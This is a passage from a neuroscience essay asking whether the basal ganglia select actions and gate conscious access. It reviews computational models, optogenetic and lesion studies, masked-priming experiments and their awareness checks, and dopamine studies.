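Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, used the network, with its loops through the thalamus and cortex, to control a small robot that searched for cylinders, picked them up and deposited them. The robot selected suitable actions across a wide range of conditions. When several actions had high salience at once, its behaviour broke down in ways that resembled the behaviour of animals in conflict. A circuit modelled on the basal ganglia can therefore organise a sequence of actions in a real body, though this doesn't establish that living basal ganglia work the same way. The robot is a fairly safe contrast case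 because it had no system for reporting or reasoning about the competing actions.

### The output as a statistical test

The constants 0.3 and 0.9 in the simplified circuit are arbitrary. In *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, Bogacz and Gurney (2007) asked what the circuit should compute if the evidence for each action is noisy and the animal wants to decide quickly without making too many mistakes.

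In one task used to study action selection, a monkey watches a field of drifting dots and moves its eyes in the direction of the drift. Visual neurons that prefer different directions supply evidence for different eye movements. The evidence for action i at time t is x_i(t). For the correct action, it comes from a normal distribution with mean μ₊. For every other action, the distribution has a lower mean, μ₋, but the same standard deviation, σ. At any one moment a wrong action may have the largest x_i, so the brain needs to add up the evidence over time. Neurons in parts of the cortex that control eye movements appear to do this, since their firing rates climb gradually while the monkey watches. The total evidence for action i is Y_i.

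The next step is to find the probability that action i is correct, given all the evidence so far. In a normal distribution, changing the mean from μ₋ to μ₊ changes the log probability of a sample x by x(μ₊ − μ₋)/σ², plus a constant. The log probability of all the evidence, if action i is correct, is therefore

ln P(evidence | i) = C + y_i, where y_i = Y_i(μ₊ − μ₋)/σ²

and C is the same for every action. If all the actions were equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

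P_i = exp(C + y_i) / Σ_j exp(C + y_j) = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

which is the softmax function that transformers also use in attention. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−ln P_i = −y_i + ln Σ_j exp(y_j)

Bogacz and Gurney proposed that the output neurons for action i fire at a rate equal to −ln P_i, where P_i is the probability that the action is correct. Since a probability is never above 1, this quantity is never negative, so it can represent a firing rate. It also falls towards zero as the action becomes more certain to be correct, which matches how the output nuclei release an action by reducing their firing.

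The animal acts as soon as one output drops below a fixed threshold, which is equivalent to one action's probability rising above a fixed level. This rule is the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test. With two alternatives, it reduces to the sequential probability ratio test, which on average needs less evidence than any other method with the same error rate. With more than two, no method is best in every case, but this one gets arbitrarily close to the fastest possible as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

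Suppose an animal acts when it is at least 80% certain, which corresponds to an output of 0.22 or less.

| Evidence y for actions 1, 2 and 3 | Output for action 1 | Probability that action 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 4, 3.5, 0 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The evidence for action 1 is equally strong in the second and third rows. The animal acts in the second row but waits in the third because action 2 has nearly as much support there.

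The two terms of the formula correspond to two routes through the basal ganglia. The direct pathway inhibits the output neurons in proportion to y_i. The subthalamic nucleus must supply the logarithm of the sum, and Bogacz and Gurney showed how it could do so with help from the external pallidum. Let S be the total activity of the subthalamic nucleus. Suppose that its neurons respond exponentially to their input, so the activity of channel i is exp(y_i − G), where G is the inhibition from the pallidum, and suppose that G = S − ln S. Adding up the channels gives

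S = Σ_j exp(y_j) × exp(−S) × S

Dividing both sides by S and taking logarithms leaves S = ln Σ_j exp(y_j), as required.

An exponential response is unusual for neurons, so this was a risky prediction. Bogacz and Gurney tested it against published recordings of seven subthalamic neurons, and an exponential curve fitted the neurons' firing rates well. In other recordings, the most influential pallidal neurons responded roughly linearly, which is close to what the formula for G requires when there are many actions. But the experimenters had injected current into the neurons, and Bogacz and Gurney called for tests with natural input. The theory applies only to well-practised tasks, in which the animal has already learned which response goes with each stimulus.

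The main benefit of the basal ganglia model is speed. In simulations with ten alternatives and a 1% error rate, a simple race, in which the first total to reach a fixed level wins, took 676 milliseconds on average to decide. The basal ganglia model took 607 milliseconds, even when Bogacz and Gurney replaced its pallidal formula with a straight line.

In the formula, every output is the same shared term minus y_i, so the action with the most evidence always has the lowest output. The basal ganglia would therefore only have to determine whether that action's lead is large enough for the animal to stop gathering evidence and act, without changing which action is ahead.

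### Evidence that the basal ganglia select

The simplest evidence that the basal ganglia's output nuclei gate actions comes from the effects of damage and drugs. If the output nuclei inhibit everything, animals hardly move unless a very strong stimulus provokes them. If experimenters silence the output to the colliculus, rats turn and bite at every touch, and monkeys make compulsive eye movements.

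Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to light, allows more precise tests. Kravitz, Freeze and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation of parkinsonian motor behaviors by optogenetic control of basal ganglia circuitry*, used it to activate one pathway at a time in the striatum of mice. Activating the direct pathway cut the firing of 8 of 10 nigral neurons to about 9% of its normal rate. Activating the indirect pathway raised the firing of 4 of 11 to 162%. In freely moving mice, activating the direct pathway on both sides of the brain made the animals freeze less and start walking more often. Activating the indirect pathway made them freeze more, start walking less often and walk more slowly. The light had no effect on control mice without the light-sensitive protein.

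The mice's gait stayed normal in both conditions, so the pathways affected whether the mice walked but did not disrupt how they coordinated their steps. Kravitz and colleagues then destroyed the dopamine supply to the same part of the striatum in other mice, which caused slowness and freezing like those in Parkinson's disease. Activating the direct pathway restored normal movement in these mice.

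The classical model predicts these results, but they are only indirect evidence about selection. The light activated many neurons of one type together, and the mice were not choosing between particular actions. The experiment shows that the basal ganglia can make movement more or less likely. Researchers could test selection by activating the channel for one action and checking whether a competing action became less likely.

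The output nuclei are also less uniform than the model implies. According to *Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons* (2013), each pathway excites some nigral neurons and inhibits others. But how well the direct pathway started movements depended on the neurons it inhibited, and how well the indirect pathway stopped them depended mostly on the neurons it excited. The result supports the idea of an inhibitory gate, as long as only some output neurons are part of it.

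Comparisons between species add weaker support. Redgrave and colleagues noted that the main nuclei have counterparts in every group of vertebrates, and that their connections and transmitters are largely the same, at least in jawed vertebrates. Stephenson-Jones and colleagues later found a very similar circuit in the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago (*Evolutionary Conservation of the Basal Ganglia as a Common Vertebrate Mechanism for Action Selection*, 2011). A circuit that has changed so little probably does something all vertebrates need. Choosing between actions is a good candidate, but so is adjusting the speed or timing of movement.

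### Choosing or committing

Recordings from animals moving naturally were the first to challenge the classical model, in which the direct pathway starts movements and the indirect pathway stops them. In mice, both pathways become more active just before a movement begins, whereas the model predicts that the indirect pathway should be quiet. *Direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia*, a commentary on this finding, asks whether the pathways are opponents or collaborators, and *Neurons under genetic control*, a review of treatments for movement disorders, calls the classical model oversimplified.

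Joint activity in the direct and indirect pathways does not fit a simple division into "go" and "stop", but action selection may require it. To turn left, a mouse might need the direct pathway to release the left turn and the indirect pathway to suppress all other actions. A recording that pools the activity of many neurons cannot distinguish this from one pathway promoting the left turn while the other suppresses it, because the recording does not show which action each neuron affects.

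Experiments by Tecuapetla, Jin and colleagues also fit the view that the direct and indirect pathways collaborate. *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* reports that animals need both pathways to start and perform learned sequences of actions smoothly. Interfering with the direct pathway slowed the start of a sequence, while either inhibiting or overactivating the indirect pathway made animals abandon the sequence. Tecuapetla and colleagues concluded that the pattern of activity across the two pathways matters more than which one is stronger.

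The timing of neural activity poses a more serious challenge to the idea that the basal ganglia select actions. In *The Basal Ganglia Do Not Select Reach Targets but Control the Urgency of Commitment*, David Thura and Paul Cisek (2017) recorded from the pallidum of monkeys choosing between reach targets while the evidence was still changing. Neurons in the motor areas of the cortex followed the evidence, but the output of the pallidum did not. It changed with the growing urgency to decide, and it reflected the chosen target only after the cortex had settled on one. If this is right, the cortex chooses the target, and the basal ganglia increase the urgency to commit and then confirm the choice.

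Doctors treat some patients with Parkinson's disease by destroying part of the pallidum or disrupting its activity with an implanted electrode. If the pallidum selected every action, these patients should have great trouble choosing what to do. But Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* that the patients' movements improve and their performance on cognitive tasks hardly suffers. Their basal ganglia were already working badly, so removing a faulty signal may help even if a healthy one is useful, but that would not explain how the patients still choose so well.

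Topalidou and colleagues propose that two competitions run in parallel, one in the basal ganglia and one in the cortex. The basal ganglia learn from rewards, while the cortex learns more slowly by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together, so it gradually picks up the choices that the basal ganglia have favoured. In their model, the cortex could still choose between familiar options after they disconnected the output of the basal ganglia, and earlier experiments had shown the same in monkeys. The model also predicted that animals choosing at random because this output was blocked would still learn which option brought more reward, even though their choices would not show it. Their experiments with macaques supported that prediction. On this view, the basal ganglia are most important for choices that an animal is still learning to make.

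In other accounts, the basal ganglia control vigour, meaning how fast or energetically an animal moves. Experiments by Kravitz and colleagues partly support this idea. Activating the direct pathway made small movements faster but did not make the mice walk faster, while activating the indirect pathway slowed both. Kravitz and colleagues suggested that the basal ganglia may translate motivation into an appropriate level of motor activity. *The basal ganglia, the ideal machinery for the cost-benefit analysis* proposes another role, weighing the costs and benefits of plans, and says the functions of the two pathways are still debated. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a more recent review, reports that activating the direct pathway in laboratory experiments rapidly improves movement, but this result does not show which account is correct.

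These proposals overlap. In Bogacz and Gurney's theory, the cortex already gathers the evidence and ranks the actions, and the basal ganglia apply a rule for when to stop deliberating. Lowering the required level of certainty over time would make the animal decide more urgently without changing the rest of the circuit. Thura and Cisek's findings still conflict with the theory, because its formula implies that pallidal output should follow the evidence throughout deliberation.

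Whether the basal ganglia remain a contrast case depends on whether the losing actions are still active in the cortex when the basal ganglia release the chosen one. If those actions are still active, the basal ganglia are still a selection circuit, even if the cortex ranked the actions. If the cortex has already silenced them, the basal ganglia have nothing left to select between. They would then be an example of commitment without access, which might still count against treating a sudden, threshold-like change as the mark of consciousness. But the competition would be in the cortex, where it is much harder to show that a person lacks access to it.

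Researchers may not be able to tell from the output of the basal ganglia how many actions were still competing in the cortex when one was released. Bogacz and Gurney added mutual inhibition between the cortical totals that subtracts the same amount c from each of them. The output then becomes −(y_i − c) + ln Σ_j exp(y_j − c), in which c cancels, so the output is unchanged. To count the actions still competing, researchers would have to record from the cortex at the moment of release.

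Some competition between actions does not need the cortex. Redgrave and colleagues cite a review of rats that had lost most of the forebrain, including the cortex. The rats could still eat, groom, mate, defend themselves and turn towards a stimulus, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupted these behaviours. A cortical circuit could not have selected these actions, although the midbrain might have. Since the global neuronal workspace is cortical, the selection happened outside it. The evidence that it happened without conscious access is weaker, because rats cannot report what they have access to.

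## Responses that compete when their triggers are not seen

People, unlike rats, can report what they saw, and psychologists use these reports in experiments with masked primes. These are stimuli shown so briefly before another stimulus that the viewer does not report seeing them. If a masked prime is linked to one response and a visible target to another, the two responses may compete even though the person knows of only one reason to act.

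### Numbers and arrows that prepare a hand

*The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) describes an experiment that Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues published in 1998. Volunteers pressed a button with one hand if a visible number, the target, was larger than 5 and with the other hand if it was smaller. A masked number, the prime, appeared just before each target. In experiments of this type, the prime typically lasts 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the target appears 60 to 120 milliseconds after the prime's onset. The volunteers could not tell whether a prime was present, but they responded 24 milliseconds faster when the prime and target called for the same hand.

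The motor cortex on each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so comparing activity on the two sides shows which hand a person is preparing to move. When the prime was 9 and the target was 1, for example, the motor cortex first prepared the hand assigned to "larger". The target then produced a much stronger signal for the other hand, and the person responded with that hand.

The primes in this experiment were numbers that the volunteers also saw as targets, so the volunteers might have learned to link each shape with a hand without processing its meaning. Abrams and Greenwald had found this kind of learning with words. After people had classified "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, the masked word "smile", which shares letters with both, favoured the "unpleasant" response. But in later experiments, including those Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues reported in *Long-Term Semantic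 Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, numbers that never appeared as targets also worked as primes. So the meaning of an unseen number can probably affect which hand a person prepares, although Dehaene knew of one failed replication. Whether people process the meaning matters little for the question of competition, because a learned link between shape and hand would still produce a response whose trigger the person had not seen.

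In *Effects of masked stimuli on motor activation*, Eimer and Schlaghecken (1998) showed people a prime arrow for 16 milliseconds, then a mask of overlapping arrows for 100 milliseconds, then a visible arrow that indicated which hand to use. People responded more slowly when the prime and the visible arrow pointed the same way. The motor cortex began to prepare the hand that matched the prime, but about 300 milliseconds after the prime's onset, the difference in activity between its two sides reversed. Eimer and Schlaghecken concluded that the brain had started a response and then suppressed it. When asked to identify the primes, people did no better than chance.

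In *Facilitatory and inhibitory effects of masked prime stimuli on motor activation*, Eimer (1999) repeated the experiment with twelve people. They took 433 milliseconds on average to respond when the prime matched the target, 405 when it was neutral and 396 when it pointed the other way. If the brain first prepares a response and then suppresses it, a matching prime should still speed up responses that are made early enough. Eimer found this pattern in a second experiment, which shortened the mask to 50 milliseconds. In the fastest tenth of responses, people took 276 milliseconds after a matching prime and 295 after an opposite one. In the slower half, they responded faster after an opposite prime.

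The suppression does not seem to require a competing response from the other hand. In one of the 1998 experiments, people used only one hand, pressing for an arrow and doing nothing for a neutral symbol. A masked arrow shown beforehand slowed their presses. When the neutral symbol appeared, they pressed by mistake on 3.3% of trials after a masked arrow, compared with 10.6% after a masked neutral symbol. In the two-unit model described earlier, a unit loses activity only when its rival is active. Here the brain seems to hold back a response that has begun but gets no further support, even without a rival.

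Kiesel, Berner and Kunde explain that researchers disagree about whether suppression causes the reversal. One alternative is that the prime and mask interact. A mask of overlapping arrows contains an arrow pointing the opposite way from the prime, and that arrow might prepare the other hand directly. Eimer's third experiment used squares and diamonds with a mask that resembled neither, and the reversal still occurred. But he did not record motor activity, so part of the effect may have been visual.

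### Which circuits hold the response back

If the basal ganglia suppress primed responses, damage to them should change the slowing that usually follows a matching prime. Aron, Schlaghecken and colleagues (2003), in *Inhibition of subliminally primed responses is mediated by the caudate and thalamus*, tested people with early Huntington's disease, which damages the striatum. The third of patients who had chorea (involuntary, jerky movements) did not show this slowing, while the other two thirds slowed more than healthy people did.

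Aron and colleagues thought the split depended on which of the striatum's output pathways had degenerated. Damage to the indirect pathway alone could cause both chorea and the loss of inhibition, while additional damage to the direct pathway could produce too much inhibition. This explanation fits the classical model, but because it can account for both too little and too much inhibition, it is hard to refute without measuring the damage in each patient. In healthy volunteers, brain scans showed that the suppression changed activity in the thalamus and in the caudate, a part of the striatum. However, Aron and colleagues looked only at regions they had chosen in advance, so the scans could not show whether the signal to suppress came from the cortex.

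*Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action* (Sumner, Nachev and colleagues, 2007) reports evidence that it does. The study included two patients with very small injuries near the midline of the frontal lobe. CB had damage to the supplementary motor area, which is involved in hand movements, and to the neighbouring supplementary eye field. JR's injury, about a third of a cubic centimetre, mainly affected the eye field. A third patient, AG, had a much larger injury just in front of these areas, in the pre-supplementary motor area. Each prime lasted 20 milliseconds and was followed by a 100-millisecond mask of random lines that contained no opposite arrow. The patients responded with their hands in one version of the task and with their eyes in another.

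| Participant | Damaged area | Effect of a matching prime on hand responses (ms) | Effect on eye movements (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people, average | none | 22 slower | 20 slower |
| AG | pre-supplementary motor area | 40 slower | 16 slower |
| JR | mainly the eye field | 34 slower | 16 faster |
| CB | supplementary motor area and eye field | 54 faster | 14 faster |

CB and JR's injuries apparently left the initial preparation intact but removed the suppression, and only for the part of the body that the damaged area helps to control. AG's results and normal results from two patients with large injuries further to the side make it unlikely that frontal injuries in general have this effect. However, the main finding is based on only two people, CB and JR.

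Sumner and colleagues concluded that the basal ganglia probably receive the inhibition rather than produce it, noting that studies of Parkinson's disease had given inconsistent results. In *Supplementary motor area activations in unconscious inhibition of voluntary action*, Boy, Husain and colleagues followed up the lesion findings by scanning healthy people and found that the supplementary motor area was more active after matching primes. This is weaker evidence than the lesions, because after a matching prime people have to revive a response they have just suppressed, and the extra activity may reflect that conflict.

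The cortex and the basal ganglia may well suppress the response together, since they are connected in loops. If so, masked priming shows that an unseen stimulus can affect a network that includes the basal ganglia, but not that responses compete within the basal ganglia.

In healthy people, the unseen prime no longer affected hand responses when the target came 500 milliseconds later. At the same delay, CB still responded 26 milliseconds faster after a matching prime. The prime's effect therefore seems to end early in healthy people partly because the brain suppresses it, not only because unseen signals fade by themselves.

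### Stop signals that nobody sees

Stopping an action on command seems more deliberate than holding back a half-prepared response does. Van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues, in *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, tested whether an unseen signal could trigger this kind of stopping. Volunteers pressed a button to indicate the direction of an arrow, but tried to hold back if the word "stop" followed and to carry on if a control word did. Each word appeared for 29 milliseconds, and strings of consonants masked it on half of the trials.

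The volunteers withheld about 54% of their responses after visible stop signals, because the experimenters kept adjusting the delay so that stopping would succeed about half the time. Masked stop signals hardly ever stopped them. In the second session they withheld 0.14% of responses after a masked "stop" and 0.06% after a masked control word, and the difference in stopping across the two sessions was not significant. But masked stop signals slowed responses by about 4 milliseconds in the faster half and 26 in the slower half. This pattern would be expected if the unseen word had started a stopping process, because a process that starts after the arrow has more time to affect a slow response.

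Electrical recordings showed a negative wave over the front of the head after both masked and visible stop signals. People with a larger wave after masked signals also slowed down more. The later P3 wave, which workspace theorists associate with ignition, was far weaker for masked signals, with a peak difference of about 1 microvolt compared with 9 for visible ones. Part of that gap may be unrelated to conscious access, because van Gaal and colleagues compared trials on which people stopped with trials on which they pressed for visible signals, but people had pressed in both conditions for masked signals.

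*Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010) reports that unseen signals to withhold a response activated the inferior frontal cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, two parts of a network for deliberate inhibition. Stronger activation was correlated with greater slowing of responses. Prefrontal activity is therefore not enough for conscious access, even when it affects behaviour.

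### Were the triggers really unseen?

All of these results depend on people not having seen the primes, and the tests of this are weak. After his second experiment, Eimer gave eight people 40 trials each of guessing the direction of the masked arrow. They were right 47.2% of the time. With only 320 guesses, that average has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a true accuracy of 54%. In the experiment with squares and diamonds, people identified 61% of primes, and two of them identified more than 80%. Those two showed the same switch from faster to slower responses as everyone else. Occasional glimpses of the prime therefore seem unlikely to explain the switch, but the switch is not evidence that people saw nothing.

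Choosing participants after the experiment causes a further problem. Van Gaal and colleagues tested whether 19 people could tell the masked word "stop" from the control word. They excluded the four who scored significantly above chance and analysed the other 15.

Each person made 192 guesses and needed at least 111 correct answers to count as above chance. Someone with a true accuracy of 55% would fall short of that about three times in four. If all 19 people had this true accuracy, the test would exclude four or five of them, and the rest would score about 53.5% on average. The people left would seem less able to see the words than those excluded, but only because their guesses had been less lucky.

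The actual figures are close to this. The 15 people who remained averaged 52.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The standard error is 2.6/√15, or about 0.67, so their average was roughly 3.6 standard errors above chance. The group probably got some information about the masked words, even though no single score was high enough to prove it.

Van Gaal and colleagues had other evidence that the stop signals were invisible. In an earlier check, when the volunteers did not know about the masked words, they never reported a masked stop signal. Visibility scores also did not correlate with slowing, though a real relationship would have been hard to detect with 15 people and a narrow range of scores.

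As in blindsight, a score above chance does not by itself amount to conscious access. A person forced to guess may draw on information that never becomes accessible or on a faint glimpse they don't trust enough to mention, and we can't tell which from the score. Sumner and colleagues' evidence is better in this respect because none of their participants scored above chance (the average was 52%) and all said they had not seen the primes.

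### Learning from unseen cues

Weak awareness checks have already undermined one influential finding. In 2008, Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn the value of masked symbols from monetary rewards and losses. Volunteers came to favour the symbols associated with gains, and activity in the ventral striatum followed the values that a learning model predicted. This would have been especially good evidence about the basal ganglia because it suggested that they could learn which action to favour from cues the person never saw.

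Skora and colleagues (2021) found no such learning when people were unaware of the cues. In a later registered replication, they first repeated the original method and obtained the apparent learning again, but a separate check could not confirm that all participants had been unaware. They then set the visibility of the cues for each person and asked about awareness on every trial, so they could remove trials on which someone had seen something. With these changes, the evidence favoured no learning.

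Some glimpses misclassified as unseen can remain in the data after trials are removed, but they would make unconscious learning look stronger, so they cannot explain why it disappeared. A better objection is that making a cue harder to see also weakens any unconscious signal it produces. Unconscious learning may therefore still be possible despite the failed replications, but there is now little reason to believe that the 2008 experiment demonstrated it.

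The evidence for masked response priming is stronger than that for reward learning from unseen cues. Priming requires a signal to last for a fraction of a second, whereas reward learning requires the brain to connect the cue with an action and a later outcome, and to remember the connection across many trials.

### The conscious part of the task

Participants had conscious access to their instructions, even if they saw none of the primes. In the number experiment, the rule for which hand to use changed halfway through, and the primes then activated the hand that the new rule required. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, Wokke, van Gaal and colleagues (2011) changed the rule from trial to trial. The same masked prime could mean "respond" or "withhold" depending on a visible instruction, and its effects changed accordingly.

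Attention also determines whether unseen stimuli affect responses. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) varied whether people could predict when the target would appear. Unseen numbers affected responses only when people could focus on the right moment. Dehaene concluded that once intentions and attention have prepared a route from stimulus to response, an unseen stimulus can travel along it automatically. On this view, the workspace may set up a competition in advance without holding all the contents that compete.

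The response to the visible target usually wins. Most of the evidence shows that an unseen stimulus can delay or speed up the winning response, not that it can determine which response wins. In *The inevitable contrast*, Morsella and Poehlman (2013) describe the activation and even the selection of action plans as possible without consciousness, but masked priming supports the claim about activation more directly.

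There is some evidence that an unseen stimulus can determine which response a person makes. In Eimer's second experiment, most errors after an opposite prime were among the fastest responses, perhaps because the hand prepared by the prime sometimes moved before the target could affect the response. Schlaghecken and Eimer later reported that unseen, masked arrows also biased which hand people used when a visible signal let them choose either hand.

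Competition that does not depend on instructions is harder to find. Looking at an object can prepare the hand to grasp it, but people normally see the object. *Evidence for a Role of a Cortico-Subcortical Network* describes an earlier experiment in which masked arrows, but not neutral symbols, increased activity in the medial premotor cortex even though people made no movement. This is closer to an unseen trigger acting without a current task, but the arrows had already become linked to a response, and activity produced by one arrow does not show that two responses were competing.

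## Whether the basal ganglia contribute to conscious access

Unseen stimuli can affect a network that includes the basal ganglia, but the basal ganglia may still help determine what people consciously see. Visual cortex, which plays a part in seeing, also responds to unseen stimuli.

The wiring of the basal ganglia gives good reason to suspect that they contribute to conscious access. They receive signals from nearly the whole cortex, and their output returns through the thalamus to frontal areas that do much more than control movement. *Conscious perception and the modulatory role of dopamine* (Boonstra, van Schouwenburg and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that link the basal ganglia to updating working memory, shifting attention and sorting images into categories. If releasing a motor area from inhibition lets a movement go ahead, releasing a prefrontal area might let a content into the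 workspace.

The basal ganglia could act as a gate, influencing which contents enter the workspace and when. They could also represent the contents themselves, with one pattern of activity in the striatum for red and another for green. Or their own activity could be conscious, regardless of how it affects the cortex.

Damage to a structure that gates conscious access should make it easier or harder for contents in general to become conscious, while damage to a structure that carries conscious contents should remove particular ones. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) describes the loss of particular contents after cortical damage. People who lose a cortical area for colour can no longer see, remember, imagine or dream in colour, whereas people who lose their retinas as adults are blind but still imagine and dream in colour.

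### Gating working memory

Working memory, the short-term store that people use to keep a phone number in mind while dialling, has to protect its content from distraction but also replace it quickly when something important comes along. In a 2006 model by Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank, the prefrontal cortex stores the content and the basal ganglia control when it is replaced.

Prefrontal neurons in the model form patches called stripes, which can keep a pattern of activity going after a stimulus ends. Each stripe has its own loop through the basal ganglia. Most of the time, the stripe holds what it already has. When "Go" neurons in the striatum fire, they release part of the thalamus from inhibition. The thalamus then sends a burst of activity to the stripe, which takes in whatever the rest of the cortex is sending it at that moment. "NoGo" neurons, which belong to the indirect pathway,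 keep the gate closed. In simplified form:

m_new = g × s + (1 − g) × m_old

Here m is the content of the stripe, s is the current input, and g is 1 to update and 0 to hold.

O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on a task that requires both. Numbers and letters appear one at a time. If the last number was 1, the target is an X straight after an A. If it was 2, the target is a Y straight after a B. Two stripes are enough for a short sequence.

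| Stimulus | Number stripe | Letter stripe | Target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | updates to 1 | empty | no |
| B | holds 1 | updates to B | no |
| Y | holds 1 | holds B | no, because the number is 1 |
| A | holds 1 | updates to A | no |
| X | holds 1 | holds A | yes |

If both stripes shared a single gate, storing the B would erase the 1. The striatum therefore has to learn which gate to open for which stimulus. In the model, it learns from dopamine signals that rise when rewards are better than expected and fall when they are worse.

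In this model, the striatum must distinguish a number from a letter to open the right gate, but the gating signal g does not contain the letter. The A itself reaches the stripe from elsewhere in the cortex.

In 2010, Andrea Stocco, Christian Lebiere and John Anderson proposed a broader role, in which the basal ganglia route information from one cortical area to another according to the situation. When someone works out that 7 and 5 make 12, for example, the basal ganglia would send the result to a speech area if the task is to answer aloud, or to a store for the next step if the task is to keep adding. This resembles the global workspace because it connects information with processes that do not normally receive it. But routing can involve sending the 12 to only one destination, whereas a broadcast makes it available to many at once.

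Trapp, Schroll and Hamker (2012), in *Open and closed loops*, connect gating directly to consciousness. In their framework, a closed loop returns activity to the cortical cells it came from, while an open loop passes it to different cells. They identify attention with open loops, which favour one stimulus over others, and consciousness with closed loops, which keep a content active and make it widely available. A stimulus remains unconscious if its activity dies out before completing one pass through the relevant closed loops, which might take about 100 milliseconds. They propose that the basal ganglia help make contents globally available, either by teaching the cortex and thalamus which loops to form or by switching those loops on and off. They do not think that consciousness resides in the basal ganglia themselves.

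These models do not imply that seeing something depends on the basal ganglia. O'Reilly and Frank designed their gate for keeping things in mind, but people can report a flash of light as it happens, without holding it in mind over a delay. Evidence about perception has to come from people who sometimes see a stimulus and sometimes miss it.

### Recordings when people miss a stimulus

Slagter, Mazaheri and colleagues (2016), in *Contributions of the ventral striatum to conscious perception*, recorded from electrodes in the ventral striatum of seven patients during an attentional-blink task. About 80 milliseconds after the first target, alpha and low beta rhythms increased more on trials where patients missed the second target than on trials where they saw it. The second target had not yet appeared, so the difference cannot be a reaction to it or preparation to report it. They suggest that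 the first target had captured too much attention. The slower theta rhythm increased only after targets that the patients saw.

A gate in the striatum would produce this early difference, since the difference comes before the content that gets in or stays out. We would also expect the difference if the cortex did the selecting and the striatum received a copy of the cortical signal. Slagter and colleagues describe striatal activity as influencing perception, but they did not change that activity to see whether perception changed.

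Single neurons in another part of the basal ganglia also behave differently when people miss a stimulus. In *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025) recorded from patients who were awake during brain surgery for Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. A device on the palm vibrated for 100 milliseconds, so weakly that patients felt it only about half the time. They waited for a cue and then said aloud whether they had felt it, so preparing a hand movement could not explain the results.

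Eight of 35 neurons recorded in the subthalamic nucleus and thalamus fired differently when patients felt a vibration than when they missed it. The difference began on average about 160 milliseconds after the vibration and lasted about 100 milliseconds. Six of the eight fired more when the patient missed the vibration. Pereira and colleagues propose that the subthalamic nucleus raises the amount of evidence needed for a conscious percept, as it seems to do for decisions. They also propose that it may gate conscious access without encoding what the person perceives.

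The single-unit model of ignition shows how such a gate could work. An input of 0.6 ignites the unit when the threshold is 0.5, but not if something raises the threshold to 0.7. Whatever raises the threshold carries none of the input's content. Once the unit has ignited, raising the threshold to 0.7 does not turn it off, because self-excitation of 2 is more than enough to keep it fully active. Such a gate would control whether a content enters the workspace but not how long it stays there.

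The evidence that the subthalamic nucleus plays this role is weak. Pereira and colleagues' percentages imply that only four of the eight neurons were among the 15 tested in the subthalamic nucleus. Two of the eight did not fire more for missed vibrations, so as few as two subthalamic neurons may have fitted the proposal. Patients also reported feeling a vibration on about a quarter of the trials without one. Some of their correct "yes" answers were therefore probably guesses, and the neurons may have influenced how willing patients were to say yes rather than what they felt.

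There is better evidence for a gate in the thalamus, which the basal ganglia inhibit. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which five patients looked for faint striped patterns while researchers recorded from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex. The thalamus responded differently to seen and unseen patterns from about 200 milliseconds, most strongly in its medial and intralaminar nuclei. Information then flowed mainly from these nuclei to the lateral prefrontal cortex. The researchers suggested that these nuclei act as a gate to perceptual consciousness. Stockart and colleagues find this plausible but say more work is needed to tell whether such responses are part of conscious perception, come before it or result from it. Even if the thalamus is a gate, something other than the basal ganglia may control it.

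### Changing dopamine

Researchers can intervene with drugs that change how dopamine acts on the striatum. Two earlier studies had linked perception to D2 receptors, a main type of dopamine receptor that is common in the striatum. Both used positron emission tomography, a scan that can estimate how strongly a tracer binds to these receptors. As Boonstra and colleagues summarise them, Van Opstal and colleagues found in 2014 that people with more binding in the right striatum saw masked digits better and identified them more accurately. Slagter and colleagues had found earlier that people with more binding had a larger attentional blink, meaning they missed the second of two targets more often.

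These results seem to conflict, since more binding went with seeing more in one task and less in the other. A gate could produce both results if it let the first target in easily and then protected that target so strongly that it kept the second one out. But the studies included only about 12 to 15 people each. With 15 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the usual level, so a study this small can detect only a very strong relationship and will tend to exaggerate any it finds. Differences between people also provide little evidence about what determines whether one person sees a particular digit.

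Boonstra and colleagues therefore ran a double-blind study in which 30 healthy volunteers took 1.5 milligrams of cabergoline, a drug that activates D2 receptors, in one session and a placebo in another. The researchers excluded volunteers who had felt ill, which left about 25 for the analysis. The masking task was much like Del Cul and colleagues' task, with a variable delay between a digit and its mask, but people said whether they were sure of each answer instead of rating the digit's visibility.

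Longer delays made the digits easier to identify, as usual, but cabergoline did not change this effect. It also had no effect on confidence or on the measured brain responses, including the P3. People still had an attentional blink, and cabergoline did not significantly change its size.

The evidence that the drug had no effect is stronger for masking than for the blink. For masking, the data favoured, by a factor of about 33, a model in which the drug did not affect how accuracy changed with delay. The factor was only about 3 for the blink, so a modest effect remains possible there.

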